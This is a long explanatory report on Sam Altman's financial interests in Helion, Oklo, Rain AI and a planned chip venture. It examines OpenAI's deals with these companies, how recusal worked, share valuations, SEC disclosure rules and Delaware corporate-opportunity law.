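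Helion once said that Polaris could demonstrate "net electricity", meaning more electricity out than in, as soon as 2024. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that the company had since reduced the goal to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which a machine could meet while using far more electricity than it produced. Helion said on its website that the fusion industry had not defined "net electricity" well and the term caused confusion. This explanation is weak because the term is in common use and Helion used it when it was raising money.

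Two physicists questioned Helion's design in papers published in 2026. Timothée Nicolas, who told Neuhauser that he is on the pessimistic side about every fusion company, concluded that a reactor like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. Karl Lackner found that the fuel nuclei probably can't stay much hotter than the electrons around them in a power plant, as Helion assumes they can. This matters because hot electrons radiate energy away. Helion replied that its energy recovery is much more efficient than historical estimates suggest, and that each pulse is over before the nuclei cool. Outsiders have trouble checking this because the company publishes little. Critics had complained about its secrecy well before these papers, as GeekWire noted in June 2026.

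Helion is building its first power plant, Orion, in Malaga, Washington. In 2023 it agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from the plant by 2028. Helion's website used to predict that Orion would produce electricity by that year, but now says only that it will "begin initial operations". Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, told a conference that the plant would "in no universe" reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. NEI Magazine, a nuclear trade journal, calls delivery to the grid by 2028 "highly improbable".

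Helion can still be a reasonable investment for someone who can afford to lose the money, because even a small chance of cheap fusion power could be worth billions. But a company choosing an electricity supplier for its data centres in 2030 needs one that will probably deliver.

### The 2022 request and the first agreement

Altman testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and that he vouched for it as a good deal. ChatGPT came out at about the same time, and OpenAI's need for computing power and electricity was about to grow enormously, so the idea had some merit.

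Shivon Zilis, who sat on the board from 2020 to 2023, was one of the directors who heard the proposal, and she described it at the trial in May 2026. She said the board knew that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had financial interests in Helion, and that neither man voted on it, according to Local News Matters. But she thought the proposed power agreement was unlike anything else the board had considered, calling it "super out of left field" and a "major bet on a speculative technology". She said it gave her a bad feeling in the pit of her stomach, and listed it among several incidents that made her worry about Altman's candour.

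Zilis has four children with Musk and worked for three of his companies. Those ties are a reason to be careful with her opinion of the deal, but they make her more believable on the facts that help Altman, because she had no motive to invent a disclosure by the man Musk was suing. The first of the ordinary safeguards seems to have worked on Helion, at least in that directors knew Altman had a stake. It is less clear whether they knew its size, but they could easily have found out, because Altman had told the press in 2021 and 2023 how much he had invested.

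Her worry about candour is odd if Altman's interests were already known. Perhaps she suspected that he would not have thought of Helion if he had no stake in it. Even when directors know about a conflict of interest, they may not know how far to discount the advice of the person who has it.

OpenAI signed its first agreement with Helion in 2024, after Zilis and most of her fellow directors had left, so she was describing a proposal whose terms may have changed before signing. The final version sounds milder than a "major bet", since it lets OpenAI buy energy if Helion gets its technology to work, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. Altman called it "a way for us to have the opportunity" to buy power in the future, and said OpenAI has never bought or received any from Helion. The contract is not public. OpenAI risked very little if it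 paid nothing for the option and can walk away, but Zilis's description fits better if OpenAI promised to buy at a set price or put money down.

Altman said he did not sign the 2024 agreement and was "recused from it on both sides", as OpenAI's chief executive and as Helion's chairman. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked what the recusal had meant in practice, Altman answered that it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", according to GeekWire.

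Both statements can be true, since Altman could have vouched for the deal in 2022 and recused himself in 2024. But recusal is supposed to prevent influence such as vouching for a deal. Altman, who told the board that Helion was a good partner, would gain the most if it agreed. As Helion's chairman, he also knew far more about the company than the directors did, which made his advice useful but hard to check.

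### The approach to SoftBank

In January 2025 Helion raised $425 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion. Around that time, SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, and Altman asked it to back Helion as well, according to Business Today's account of the Journal's reporting. SoftBank agreed, and its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the deal personally, which surprised some of his staff. SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 was among the existing shareholders that invested again in June 2026.

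In this case Altman was asking a favour of SoftBank, which was negotiating with OpenAI, rather than of OpenAI itself. SoftBank had a reason to agree even if it thought little of fusion, because it wanted a good relationship with OpenAI's chief executive and good terms on a much larger deal. Once Altman had received the favour, he had a reason to give SoftBank generous terms on that deal.

If SoftBank had received 1% more OpenAI stock for its $40 billion, the extra shares would have been worth $400 million, nearly as much as Helion's January round. OpenAI's other owners, including the charity, would have borne the cost, but Altman would have borne almost none of it because he had no direct equity. There is no evidence that any such trade took place. Son's personal involvement doesn't prove much, because he is well known for making large bets on his own judgment.

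Still, the recusal policy did not cover this conflict, because it applies only to deals between OpenAI and Altman's companies, and OpenAI was not a party to SoftBank's investment in Helion. OpenAI's board would have had to know about the request and then either forbid it or have someone else negotiate with SoftBank. It is unclear whether the directors knew.

### The proposal to invest $500 million

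About a year later, Helion needed money again. The Journal reported in April 2026 that the company was behind on its promised breakthrough and running low on cash. Helion hoped to raise about $1 billion, and Altman proposed that OpenAI invest roughly half of that, valuing Helion at around $35 billion.

OpenAI staff who reviewed the proposal doubted that Helion's technology would work. In a letter asking Altman about OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies, the House Oversight Committee (2026) quoted the Journal's report that the proposal "unnerved" some employees and that some stayed out of a Slack channel set up to discuss the deal because they feared their messages might end up in court. Altman took no part in the formal decision, and OpenAI declined to invest.

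The refusal is good evidence for Altman's side. It shows that people at OpenAI could refuse him a deal he plainly wanted, even with much of his own wealth at stake, which they would not have done if the company existed to enrich him.

The empty Slack channel is evidence on the other side. Directors who decide without the interested person depend on what staff tell them, and some staff did not want to put their doubts in writing. They may have raised them in person, and the final decision was right. But an internal review works badly when the reviewers worry about subpoenas, and in a closer case the missing opinions could have changed the result.

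### What the investment would have been worth to Altman

Altman's stake in Helion was worth $1.7 billion at the company's $5.4 billion valuation. That is about 31% of the company, close to the third he confirmed in court. At a $35 billion valuation, OpenAI's $500 million would have bought about 1.4% of Helion, and Altman's 31% would have risen on paper by just over $9 billion, to about $11 billion.

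That figure leaves out dilution, the drop in existing shareholders' percentages when a company issues new shares. If the $35 billion included the $1 billion of new money, existing shareholders would have kept 34/35 of the company, and Altman's stake would have been worth $10.7 billion. His gain would still have been about $9 billion. The table applies the same method to the other prices, on the assumption that each valuation includes the new money, that Altman neither bought nor sold shares, and that Helion issued no other shares after January 2025.

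| Round | Helion's valuation | Altman's stake on paper |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025, completed | $5.4 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Proposed, with $500 million from OpenAI | $35 billion | $10.7 billion |
| Reduced target after OpenAI declined | $15 billion | $4.6 billion |
| June 2026, completed | $15.5 billion | $4.7 billion |

The difference between the proposed round and the completed one is about $6 billion, which is roughly how much Altman's paper wealth would have grown if OpenAI had agreed. The estimate is rough because other investors might have refused to invest at $35 billion whatever OpenAI did.

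OpenAI's possible loss was much smaller. If the June 2026 price was about right, Helion with $1 billion of new cash would have been worth about $16 billion, and the 1.4% that OpenAI got for its $500 million would have been worth about $230 million. OpenAI would have overpaid by about $270 million, and Altman's 31% of that comes to about $84 million.

The two estimates of his gain are $84 million and $9 billion. The smaller figure counts only the value that would have moved from OpenAI to him. The larger one arises because a new price applies to every existing share as well as the few that change hands. Much of that gain could have disappeared at the next funding round, and Altman could not easily have sold a third of a private company at that price. New investors in a start-up also usually get the right to be paid first if it fails or sells for a low price, so older shares are worth less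 than the headline valuation implies.

Paper wealth still helps Altman borrow, because banks normally lend more against more valuable shares. It is unclear whether the shares he pledged to JPMorgan include his Helion shares.

### The 50-gigawatt agreement and Altman's exit from the board

After turning down the investment, OpenAI made a separate agreement with Helion for the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power by 2035, Business Today reported. That is the output of about 25 Hoover Dams. Axios had described the terms under discussion on 23 March 2026. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (Lamba, 2026) reports that OpenAI would get a guaranteed share of Helion's production, initially 12.5%, and that talks centred on 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 by 2035.

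These numbers are hard to take seriously as a forecast. Helion has said that each of its reactors will generate 50 megawatts, so OpenAI's 5 gigawatts (5,000 megawatts) would take 100 reactors. If that were an eighth of Helion's output, Helion would need 800 reactors by 2030. Business Ghana's *Helion in talks with OpenAi* does the same calculation for 2035 and arrives at another 7,200. Helion, which has yet to finish one reactor, would have to build about four a day for those five years.

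A right to buy power costs OpenAI little if the power never arrives, provided OpenAI doesn't plan around it. The right is valuable to Helion even before it delivers any power. Business Today reported that Helion has cited the contract in talks with prospective investors. Although OpenAI refused to back Helion's valuation with its own money, the contract let Helion, a start-up with no revenue, tell investors that one of the world's best-known companies wanted a thousand times the output of its first plant.

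Large customers often ask start-ups for warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, because they know their name is valuable to the start-up. Business Today's account of the agreement mentions none. If OpenAI got no shares, the rise in Helion's value from the contract went entirely to Helion's existing owners, nearly a third of it to Altman. If OpenAI did get shares, or an exceptionally low price for the electricity, it may have struck a good bargain.

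Altman announced on the day of the Axios report that he had left Helion's board. He said that serving on both boards had become untenable as the companies began to explore working together "at significant scale". In a post quoted by Business Today (2026), he added that he would still have a financial interest in Helion and so would "still be recused from negotiations", but that leaving would make governance easier for both companies. He later told the court that he knew of a second agreement between the companies in March 2026 but wasn't familiar with its details.

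Leaving Helion's board ended Altman's duty to bargain for the company but did not affect his shares, which account for nearly all of what he stands to gain. Axios reported that the talks were already "advanced" on the day he left, and if the agreement dates from March, the companies had at most eight days left to finish it. They almost certainly did most of the negotiating while he was still on the board. He had also stayed on the board for more than a year after the first agreement.

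Altman said under oath that he did not know what was in the contract. That fits his account that he stayed out of the negotiation, since a chief executive who had been quietly running it would have known the terms.

### Helion's funding after OpenAI declined

Without OpenAI's $500 million, Helion cut its target to $250 million at a $15 billion valuation. In June 2026, however, it announced that it had raised $465 million at a $15.5 billion valuation (Helion, 2026). Stiffler (2026) reports in *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty* that Helion raised a further $35 million in September.

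Helion's valuation had almost tripled in seventeen months, although the company still had not produced net electricity. Mathur (2026), in *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round*, links the financing to surging demand for electricity from AI data centres. That demand has also lifted many energy companies with no connection to Altman. The results from Polaris may also have helped. It is unclear how much the OpenAI contract contributed, but Helion evidently thought it worth mentioning.

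Thrive Capital led the round and so had the most influence on the price. It is also a major investor in OpenAI, and the Journal describes it as closely associated with Altman. Its judgment of Helion is therefore less independent than that of an investor without those ties. But Thrive was risking its clients' money, and about a dozen other investors, including Ford's executive chairman, Bill Ford, also put money at risk.

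The US government also plans to invest in Helion. In October 2026 the Commerce Department said it planned to put in $175 million in return for non-voting shares, according to Stenlund (2026), in *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag*, which cites the Financial Times. The money is meant for developing American-made chips that can handle the huge electrical pulses in Helion's machines, according to Stiffler (2026), in *Fusion startup Helion lines up potential $175M CHIPS award*. Such chips could have other uses even if fusion falls short of expectations, so the award is weak evidence that Helion will deliver power on time.

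### The case for the deals

OpenAI needs a great deal of electricity and, like its competitors, faces a shortage. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have all made deals with nuclear or fusion companies. Because nobody knows which technologies will work, it makes sense for a large buyer to acquire cheap options on several of them, including some that will probably fail. A cheap option on Helion would be worth having even if the company's chance of success were one in twenty.

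Microsoft's contract with Helion is the best argument that an outsider could want Helion's power. Microsoft signed in May 2023, before OpenAI did, and Altman had no post at Microsoft. The steelmaker Nucor has no evident reason to please Altman, and GeekWire reported that it also has an agreement with Helion, for a reactor to run one of its mills, with a target date of 2030.

Microsoft's contract with Helion is an imperfect comparison. Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest investor and signed the contract a few months after agreeing to put $10 billion into OpenAI, so it had strong reason to stay on good terms with Altman. I know of no evidence that this influenced the contract, and Microsoft has its own energy specialists. It also ordered only 50 megawatts from one plant, Orion, and a company of its size could replace that power without much trouble if the plant ran late.

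The case for the $500 million investment is weaker, because OpenAI would have paid in advance for something it might never get. Its defenders could say that equity was the better deal, because if an OpenAI contract makes Helion more valuable, OpenAI ought to own some of Helion before it signs. That is a sound argument for buying at the old valuation of $5.4 billion, but at $35 billion, most of the benefit would already have gone to the existing shareholders.

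### Whether recusal from the decision was enough

Altman has a respectable defence under Delaware's standard of informed approval by disinterested directors. The board knew of his interest in 2022, he and Brockman did not vote, and he says he stayed out of the approvals that followed. A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that Altman had recused himself from a potential deal with OpenAI. Someone had to bring up Helion for OpenAI to consider it, and it would be unreasonable to forbid the person who knew most about the company to do so.

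But Altman had already shaped the decision by proposing Helion. OpenAI's directors and staff had to decide whether to accept it, when they might otherwise have asked which fusion company, if any, was the best partner. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a Massachusetts competitor, aims to produce power in the early 2030s and has raised close to $3 billion, about twice as much as Helion. In June 2026 it announced that five peer-reviewed papers had validated the physics of its approach. A buyer with no connection to either company would at least have compared them.

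In court, Altman described his recusal as covering "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", which leaves out both the proposal and the negotiations. In his March post, he said he was staying out of negotiations. The broader recusal is the better rule, but it would still have allowed him to propose the $500 million investment and tell the board that Helion was a good deal.

A stricter rule would let Altman tell OpenAI once, in writing, about Helion, his stake in it and what he knows about its problems, and then require him to take no further part in the matter. Someone outside his chain of command would evaluate Helion and ask other suppliers for offers. Such a person is hard to find among OpenAI's executives, since Brockman, the obvious substitute, also held an interest in Helion. A committee of independent directors with its own engineers could do the work.

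Even that rule would miss the conflict in Altman's decisions about buying power from Helion's competitors. He testified that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing resources, and for years he did so while chairing Helion's board. He can recuse himself from every decision about Helion and still decide how much electricity OpenAI buys from other suppliers. Every long-term contract that OpenAI signs for gas, solar or conventional nuclear power leaves less demand for Helion to fill.

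## Oklo, the listed nuclear company Altman chaired

Oklo, which designs small nuclear reactors, is the other energy company in which Altman has held a large stake. He chaired its board from 2015 until April 2025, when he resigned as Oklo was seeking AI companies as customers. OpenAI was a possible customer, but the two companies have not announced a contract. Oklo is listed on the New York Stock Exchange, so much more is public about Altman's stake in it than about his stake in Helion.

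### Small reactors and an early stake

Oklo's reactors use fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium, which has supplied electricity since the 1950s. Most nuclear plants use water to slow the neutrons that split the atoms. Oklo plans fast reactors, which don't slow the neutrons and can run on fuel recycled from older reactors. Nuclear Engineering International puts each unit's output at 15 to 100 megawatts, compared with roughly 1,000 for a conventional reactor. In 2023, S&P Global reported an expected cost of less than $60 million for the 15-megawatt design.

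The physics of Oklo's reactors is much less doubtful than that of Helion's, and the company's main difficulties are licensing, fuel and cost. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected Oklo's first licence application in January 2022 because the company had not supplied enough information.

Jacob DeWitte and Caroline Cochran, a married couple who studied nuclear engineering at MIT, founded Oklo in 2013. Y Combinator invested about $120,000 early on, and Altman oversaw the investment, according to SPACInsider (2023). Altman's firm, Hydrazine, invested through its second fund in about 2015. He became chairman that year, long before OpenAI needed a power supplier.

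### How a SPAC pays its sponsor

Oklo went public in May 2024 by merging with AltC Acquisition Corp., a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC). A SPAC is a shell with no business that sells shares to the public, usually at $10 each, puts the money in a trust and looks for a private company to merge with. The private company then takes the SPAC's place on the stock exchange. If the SPAC doesn't complete a merger by its deadline, usually about two years, it returns the money. Shareholders who dislike the chosen company can also ask for their money back.

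Oklo says Altman and Churchill Capital co-founded AltC in July 2021. Churchill is the SPAC business of Michael Klein, a former Citigroup banker. Altman was AltC's chief executive.

A SPAC's organisers, known as its sponsor, take most of their pay in "founder shares", which they buy for almost nothing. According to its offering document on CapEdge, AltC planned to sell 40 million shares to the public for $400 million. The sponsor would hold another 11.25 million, most of them founder shares that cost a quarter of a cent each. The public would pay $10 a share, but the $400 million divided by all 51.25 million shares comes to $7.80 in cash per share.

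These terms give a sponsor a reason to prefer a bad merger to none. If AltC's shares had fallen to $5 after a merger, public investors would have lost half their money, while each founder share would still have been worth 2,000 times its cost. Without a merger, the founder shares would have been worthless. AltC's sponsor reduced this incentive by agreeing to subject all the founder shares it kept to "performance hurdles", which usually means the sponsor forfeits shares unless the price reaches certain levels.

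### Altman on both sides of the merger

Altman was both Oklo's chairman and a co-founder of AltC when the companies announced their merger in July 2023 (Confino, 2023). According to the merger filing, as quoted in Ithildin's unofficial dossier *Sam Altman*, he suggested Oklo as a merger partner in a phone call with Klein in October 2022. He recused himself from the merger on both boards after the companies had signed a letter of intent.

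Altman proposed the partner before recusing himself, as he did with Helion, which he brought to OpenAI's board at about the same time. But AltC had to tell its shareholders about the phone call, the recusal and his financial interests before they voted. OpenAI was not involved in the merger, so the people at risk from this conflict were the other shareholders of Oklo and AltC.

The deal valued Oklo at $850 million before the new money, a valuation the companies described as roughly half that of comparable deals. A low price was good for AltC's shareholders and bad for Oklo's, and Altman owed loyalty to both. AltC (2024) reported that almost 100% of the votes cast, representing about 72.7% of its shares, favoured the merger. The vote is weaker evidence of a fair deal than it looks, because a SPAC's shareholders can vote for a merger and still take their money back.

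### What Altman owned

Ithildin gives these share counts, which it takes from SEC filings:

| Date | Shares connected with Altman | Where they were |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 6,735,700 | AltC's sponsor |
| April 2024 | About 3,150,000 after the merger | Hydrazine's second fund |
| 14 November 2024 | 9,968,079 (8.2% of Oklo) | Altman's trust, Hydrazine's second fund and Apollo Projects |
| 6 March 2025 | 6,650,402 (4.8%) | Altman's trust, a holding company and Apollo Projects |

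These numbers are probably right, though the dossier draws some far-fetched conclusions elsewhere. The later totals equal the sum of their components, and 4.8% matches Oklo's share count. AltC Sponsor's *Schedule 13G/A* also records that the sponsor distributed its shares.

To understand the first two rows, an outsider needs to know how a filing defines ownership. Under SEC rules, a person "beneficially owns" shares if he can vote them or decide whether to sell them. Klein controlled the sponsor, so Altman beneficially owned none of its shares, although he had an economic interest in 6.7 million of them, nearly half. Altman did control Hydrazine's millions of shares, but their value belonged largely to other investors. When the fund distributed its 3.7 million Oklo shares in March 2025, Altman's trust and holding company received 11% of them. The University of Michigan, a large investor in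 the fund, was probably among the other recipients.

By the end of 2024, the sponsor's shares were worth far more than they had cost. Oklo's stock closed the year at $21.23, judging by the company's valuation of its executives' share awards. At that price, 6,735,700 shares were worth about $143 million. Of these, the 6,035,600 founder shares would have cost about $15,000, at a quarter of a cent each. The rest were "private placement" shares, which sponsors normally buy at the public price to cover a SPAC's expenses, so Altman's interest in them probably cost about $7 million.

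According to Ithildin, Altman also had an economic interest in about 4 million Oklo shares held by Y Combinator entities. The size of that interest is unclear, as is the size of his interest in Y Combinator's stake in OpenAI.

### Why Altman resigned

Altman resigned as chairman and director on 22 April 2025. Oklo's *Form 8-K* (2025), the notice a listed company files after an important event, states that his decision was "not due to any disagreement with the Company". This rules out a quarrel over how Oklo was run but doesn't explain why he left. Oklo used almost the same words about Chris Wright, a director who had left that February to become US Energy Secretary.

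In Oklo's press release, Altman said the company was exploring partnerships to supply clean energy, particularly for AI, and added, "I believe now is the right time for me to step down". Cochran said Oklo would continue to explore partnerships with leading AI companies, "including potentially with OpenAI".

Neither document contains the words "conflict of interest", but the trade press described the departure in those terms. Dalton (2025), in *Sam Altman Steps Down As Chair Of Nuclear Startup Oklo*, wrote that Altman was leaving to avoid a conflict ahead of talks between Oklo and OpenAI on an energy supply agreement. NBC Miami's *Sam Altman steps down as Oklo board chair* said more loosely that the move would give Oklo more flexibility to explore partnerships with OpenAI or other big data-centre companies. Dalton is very likely right, since it is hard to see why else the search for AI customers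 would have made this the right time to go.

If Oklo and OpenAI had not yet begun talks, Altman's departure from Oklo's board was better timed than his departure from Helion's, which came when negotiations with OpenAI were already advanced. But the phrase "continue to explore" could mean that Oklo and OpenAI had already been in contact.

### Talks, agreements and purchases

There is no public evidence that OpenAI has agreed to buy anything from Oklo, and it is unclear whether the expected talks took place. Oklo is not in the trial exhibit listing Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, and Musk's lawyers had every reason to make that list complete. A listed company must also promptly disclose a major contract outside its ordinary business, and Oklo would have had a further reason to announce one with OpenAI because it would have raised the share price. A small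 or preliminary agreement could still have escaped notice.

Some of Oklo's agreements with other companies are much firmer than others. In December 2024, while Altman was chairman, Oklo announced a "non-binding" agreement with Switch, a data-centre operator, for 12 gigawatts of reactors through 2044. Switch did not have to buy any power under it, but the two companies expected to sign binding contracts as projects progressed.

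Meta, one of OpenAI's main competitors, has gone further and is paying in advance for some of the power from a planned 1.2-gigawatt campus in Ohio. Nuclear News' *Meta’s new nuclear deals with Oklo and TerraPower* (2026) describes an agreement that could support as many as sixteen Oklo reactors there, or 75 megawatts per reactor. At that size, Switch's 12 gigawatts would take 160 reactors. In November 2026, Oklo signed contracts to buy enriched uranium for the campus from Centrus Energy, with support from Meta's prepayment (Oklo, 2026). Fuel deliveries should begin in 2029, and the campus could start producing power in 2030 at the earliest.

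The Meta deal is the best evidence that a large buyer with no reason to please Altman could want Oklo's reactors. It also helps Oklo cover its costs. dpa-AFX's *Oklo Inc. Q3 Loss Climbs* (2026) reports a third-quarter loss of $41.75 million.

### What leaving the board changed

Altman's resignation ended his duty of loyalty to Oklo, but he kept his shares. His later exit from Helion's board had the same effect. He lost no pay by resigning from Oklo, because he had waived his director's fees and share awards. Oklo's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2025), which tells shareholders what they will vote on at the annual meeting, reports this waiver and shows that the three directors who accepted their fees and awards received between $176,316 and $189,228 each for 2024.

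DeWitte sold some of his shares for about $23 each on 27 March 2025. At that price, Altman's 6.65 million shares would have been worth about $153 million. In its annual report, Oklo (2026) valued the stock held by people other than its directors and executives at about $7 billion on 30 June 2025, which suggests a share price of roughly $50 to $60. If Altman still had all his shares, they were then worth $330 million to $400 million, so he could have gained well over $150 million in three months without Oklo receiving any contract from OpenAI.

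Altman would still gain from such a contract, but much less than from one that helped Helion. With 4.8% of Oklo and no direct equity in OpenAI, he would gain about 5 cents from each dollar OpenAI overpaid, compared with 31 cents for Helion. A contract that raised Oklo's share price by 10% from $23 would have added about $15 million to his wealth.

Altman's departure from the board also removed one of the checks on a deal with OpenAI. Oklo's policy, with some exceptions, required its audit committee to approve any transaction above $120,000 in which a director or an owner of more than 5% had a material interest. The policy also covered companies that employed such people, so it would normally have applied to a power contract with OpenAI while Altman was chairman. The Hydrazine distribution took his stake below 5% on 6 March, and he left the board 47 days later.

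There is no sign that Hydrazine distributed the shares for this purpose. The fund had held its stake for about ten years, and venture funds of that age normally pass listed shares on to their investors. But the distribution meant that Oklo's committee no longer had to decide whether the terms were fair. OpenAI's board would have to decide instead, because Altman still had a conflict there. Even as a listed company, OpenAI might not have to publish the board's conclusion, since his stake was below the 10% threshold in Item 404.

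### What outsiders can learn about a listed company

A listed company's proxy statement shows how many shares are held by each director, top executive and owner of more than 5%. Oklo's 2025 table shows DeWitte and Cochran with a combined 18.2%. Altman is not in the table. He was still chairman on the date Oklo used to count the shares, but he resigned the day it filed the statement, and his stake was below the 5% threshold.

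Directors, top executives and owners of more than 10% of a company's shares must also report their trades, usually within two business days. For example, MT Newswires' *Oklo Insider Sold Shares Worth $4,978,265, According to a Recent SEC Filing* (2025) reported that DeWitte had sold 216,000 shares five days earlier. Altman generally no longer has to report his trades, so the public cannot tell how many shares he has now. In *Sam Altman-Backed Oklo Signs Agreement With US DOE For Radioisotope Pilot Plant*, Dalton (2026) still called him a major investor in January 2026. If he had sold nothing, new share issues would have reduced his stake to about 3.8% by March 2026.

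The accuracy of these reports depends on the forms that insiders file. According to Ithildin, Altman's first ownership report after the merger listed no shares, although the merger filing had attributed about 3 million shares to him through Hydrazine. A later correction may have resolved this, and Oklo told shareholders it believed its directors had complied with the reporting rules for 2024.

Outsiders could not normally have found most of these facts for a private company. Helion, for example, does not have to publish how many shares Altman owns, whether he sells any, its deals with companies connected to him or how its board handles those deals. The value of his Helion stake at the end of 2025 became public because Musk sued. Because Oklo is listed, anyone could look up the price of the founder shares, the October 2022 phone call, the recusal and the waived fees.

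A private company also does not have to tell the public when its chairman leaves. As a listed company, Oklo had to report Altman's resignation within four business days and would have had to describe any disagreement behind it. His remarks about AI partnerships were voluntary, and a private company could have published them too. Altman himself publicly explained his departure from Helion, which is private.

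## Rain AI, Cerebras and the plan for a new chip company

Chips cost OpenAI even more than electricity, and Altman has had interests in that market too. He invested in two chip start-ups, Rain AI and Cerebras, before OpenAI agreed to buy anything from either. In autumn 2023 he was also raising money for a new chip company, and it is still unclear who was meant to own it.

OpenAI had good reasons to look for new chip suppliers, regardless of who ran it. Most large AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs) made by Nvidia. Data Center Dynamics' *Before he was fired, OpenAI's Altman sought billions for AI chip venture* reported that shortages of these chips had limited how much OpenAI could train its models and caused problems in running ChatGPT. Nvidia also charged a huge premium. That OpenAI talked to chip start-ups is therefore weak evidence of Altman's motives. Which start-ups it chose,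 and on what terms, matters more.

### Rain AI and the $51 million letter

Rain, founded in 2017, wanted to build chips that calculate close to where they store data. An ordinary processor spends much of its time and power moving data to and from separate memory chips, so a design that avoids this could be faster and cheaper to run.

Altman invested in Rain's seed round in 2018, according to The Information. WIRED reported in December 2023 that he had put in more than $1 million of his own money. In 2019, the year he became OpenAI's chief executive, OpenAI signed a letter of intent to spend $51 million on Rain's chips once they were available.

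The letter was non-binding, and the purchase depended on a successful trial of the chips, so OpenAI risked almost nothing by signing. It never bought any chips. WIRED found that Rain had nonetheless described the agreement to investors, much as Helion later did with its power contract. Rain raised $25 million in 2022, though how much the letter helped is unknown.

Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Aramco, led that round. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the Biden administration had forced Prosperity7 to sell its Rain shares after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examines foreign investments for national security risks. The order concerned Saudi access to American chip technology, not Altman's conflict of interest. But it suggested that U.S. officials would closely examine the Gulf money Altman was then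 trying to raise for a larger chip company.

Rain later tried to sell itself and failed. The Information reported that almost all of Rain's employees had left and that OpenAI had looked at the company but bought only some of its patents. OpenAI did not rescue Rain even though Altman owned shares in it, which is evidence in his favour, as is OpenAI's refusal to invest in Helion. OpenAI could easily have got his money back for him by buying Rain at a generous price, and outsiders would not have found the purchase of a small chip company very strange.

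The patent purchase was still a deal with a company in which OpenAI's chief executive held shares. When a failing start-up sells its patents, the money usually goes first to creditors and then to investors, so Altman could have received some of it if the price was high enough. The price is not public. Patents are hard to value, and a failing company rarely has several bidders whose offers would indicate the patents' value, so OpenAI would have needed someone independent to set or check the price.

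Rain is also missing from the trial exhibit of Altman's holdings, although the exhibit covered companies that had done business with OpenAI. Perhaps Musk's lawyers did not count a patent sale as business, or the shares had become worthless. Rain's omission makes the absence of other companies, such as Oklo, weaker evidence that they never dealt with OpenAI.

### Raising money for Tigris

In the weeks before OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, Altman travelled to the Middle East to raise money for a chip company code-named Tigris. Fortune's *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East* (2023), which carried Bloomberg's reporting, said the company would make chips similar to Google's Tensor Processing Units. These chips are specialized for AI arithmetic, which can make them cheaper to run than GPUs. Altman wanted to compete with Nvidia and reduce OpenAI's costs.

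Altman discussed Tigris, the proposed chip company, and a separate plan for an AI device with SoftBank, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala and others. He was seeking tens of billions of dollars for the two ventures together. Microsoft was interested in backing the chip company, according to Fortune's sources, but talks were at an early stage and the company did not yet exist.

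The reported sums soon became much larger. In early 2024, Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI's Sam Altman in discussions with investors and chip manufacturers* described a plan that included a worldwide network of chip factories. In February, The Wall Street Journal reported that the project could require $5 trillion to $7 trillion, roughly ten to thirteen times the chip industry's 2023 worldwide sales of about $527 billion. Altman later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had never said he was raising $7 trillion. The Journal's figure is easier to believe as a guess at what many companies would spend on factories, power and data centres over many years than as money for one start-up.

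If Altman had owned a large part of such a company, his conflict of interest would have been far worse than at Rain. If he held 10% of a supplier that sold OpenAI $10 billion of chips a year, a 1% price increase would cost OpenAI $100 million a year, and his share of that would be $10 million. Every's *The Case Against Sam Altman* (2023), an opinion piece published the week he was dismissed, compared the plan to Adam Neumann leasing buildings he owned to WeWork, the office company he ran. It suggested putting chips, models and devices under one holding company so that all of OpenAI's investors would benefit.

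### The corporate opportunity doctrine

A chief executive who starts a company to supply his employer may also be taking a business opportunity that belongs to his employer. The corporate opportunity doctrine, which is part of the duty of loyalty, forbids taking such opportunities.

The leading case, *Guth v. Loft*, has much in common with the Tigris story. In the early 1930s, Charles Guth was president of Loft, a chain of sweet shops with soda fountains. He thought Coca-Cola charged too much for its syrup and looked for a cheaper drink. When the company that owned Pepsi-Cola went bankrupt, Guth and a partner acquired the recipe and trademark for a new company of their own. Guth built it up with Loft's money and staff, and Loft became its main customer. In 1939, Delaware's Supreme Court made him hand over his Pepsi shares to Loft.

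The same court gave a fuller test in *Broz v. Cellular Information Systems* in 1996. A judge asks whether the corporation could afford the opportunity, whether it was in the corporation's line of business, whether the corporation had an interest or a reasonable expectation in it, and whether taking it would conflict with the officer's duties to the corporation. No single factor decides the case. The court cleared Robert Broz, who had bought a mobile-phone licence for his own company while he was a director of Cellular Information Systems, partly because Cellular was short of money and had no interest in the licence. It added that an officer need not always offer an opportunity to the board first, but that doing so gives him a kind of safe harbour.

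If Altman meant to own Tigris himself, three of the four answers would have gone against him. OpenAI did not make chips, but Reuters reported in October 2023, as Data Center Dynamics noted, that it was exploring making its own and had evaluated a company it might buy. That makes chips a plausible extension of OpenAI's business and gives OpenAI an interest in the opportunity. Selling chips to OpenAI while running it would also have put Altman's own interests in clear conflict with his duties as chief executive.

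OpenAI could have sought money for the chip company from the same outside investors Altman was asking. His best argument for keeping the company separate would have been that OpenAI didn't have tens of billions of dollars, and that a chip company can spend heavily for years before it sells anything. But Altman didn't have the money either. According to Fortune, SoftBank and others had hoped to buy OpenAI shares in a sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, but were put on a waiting list. Meanwhile, Altman urged investors to consider his new ventures.

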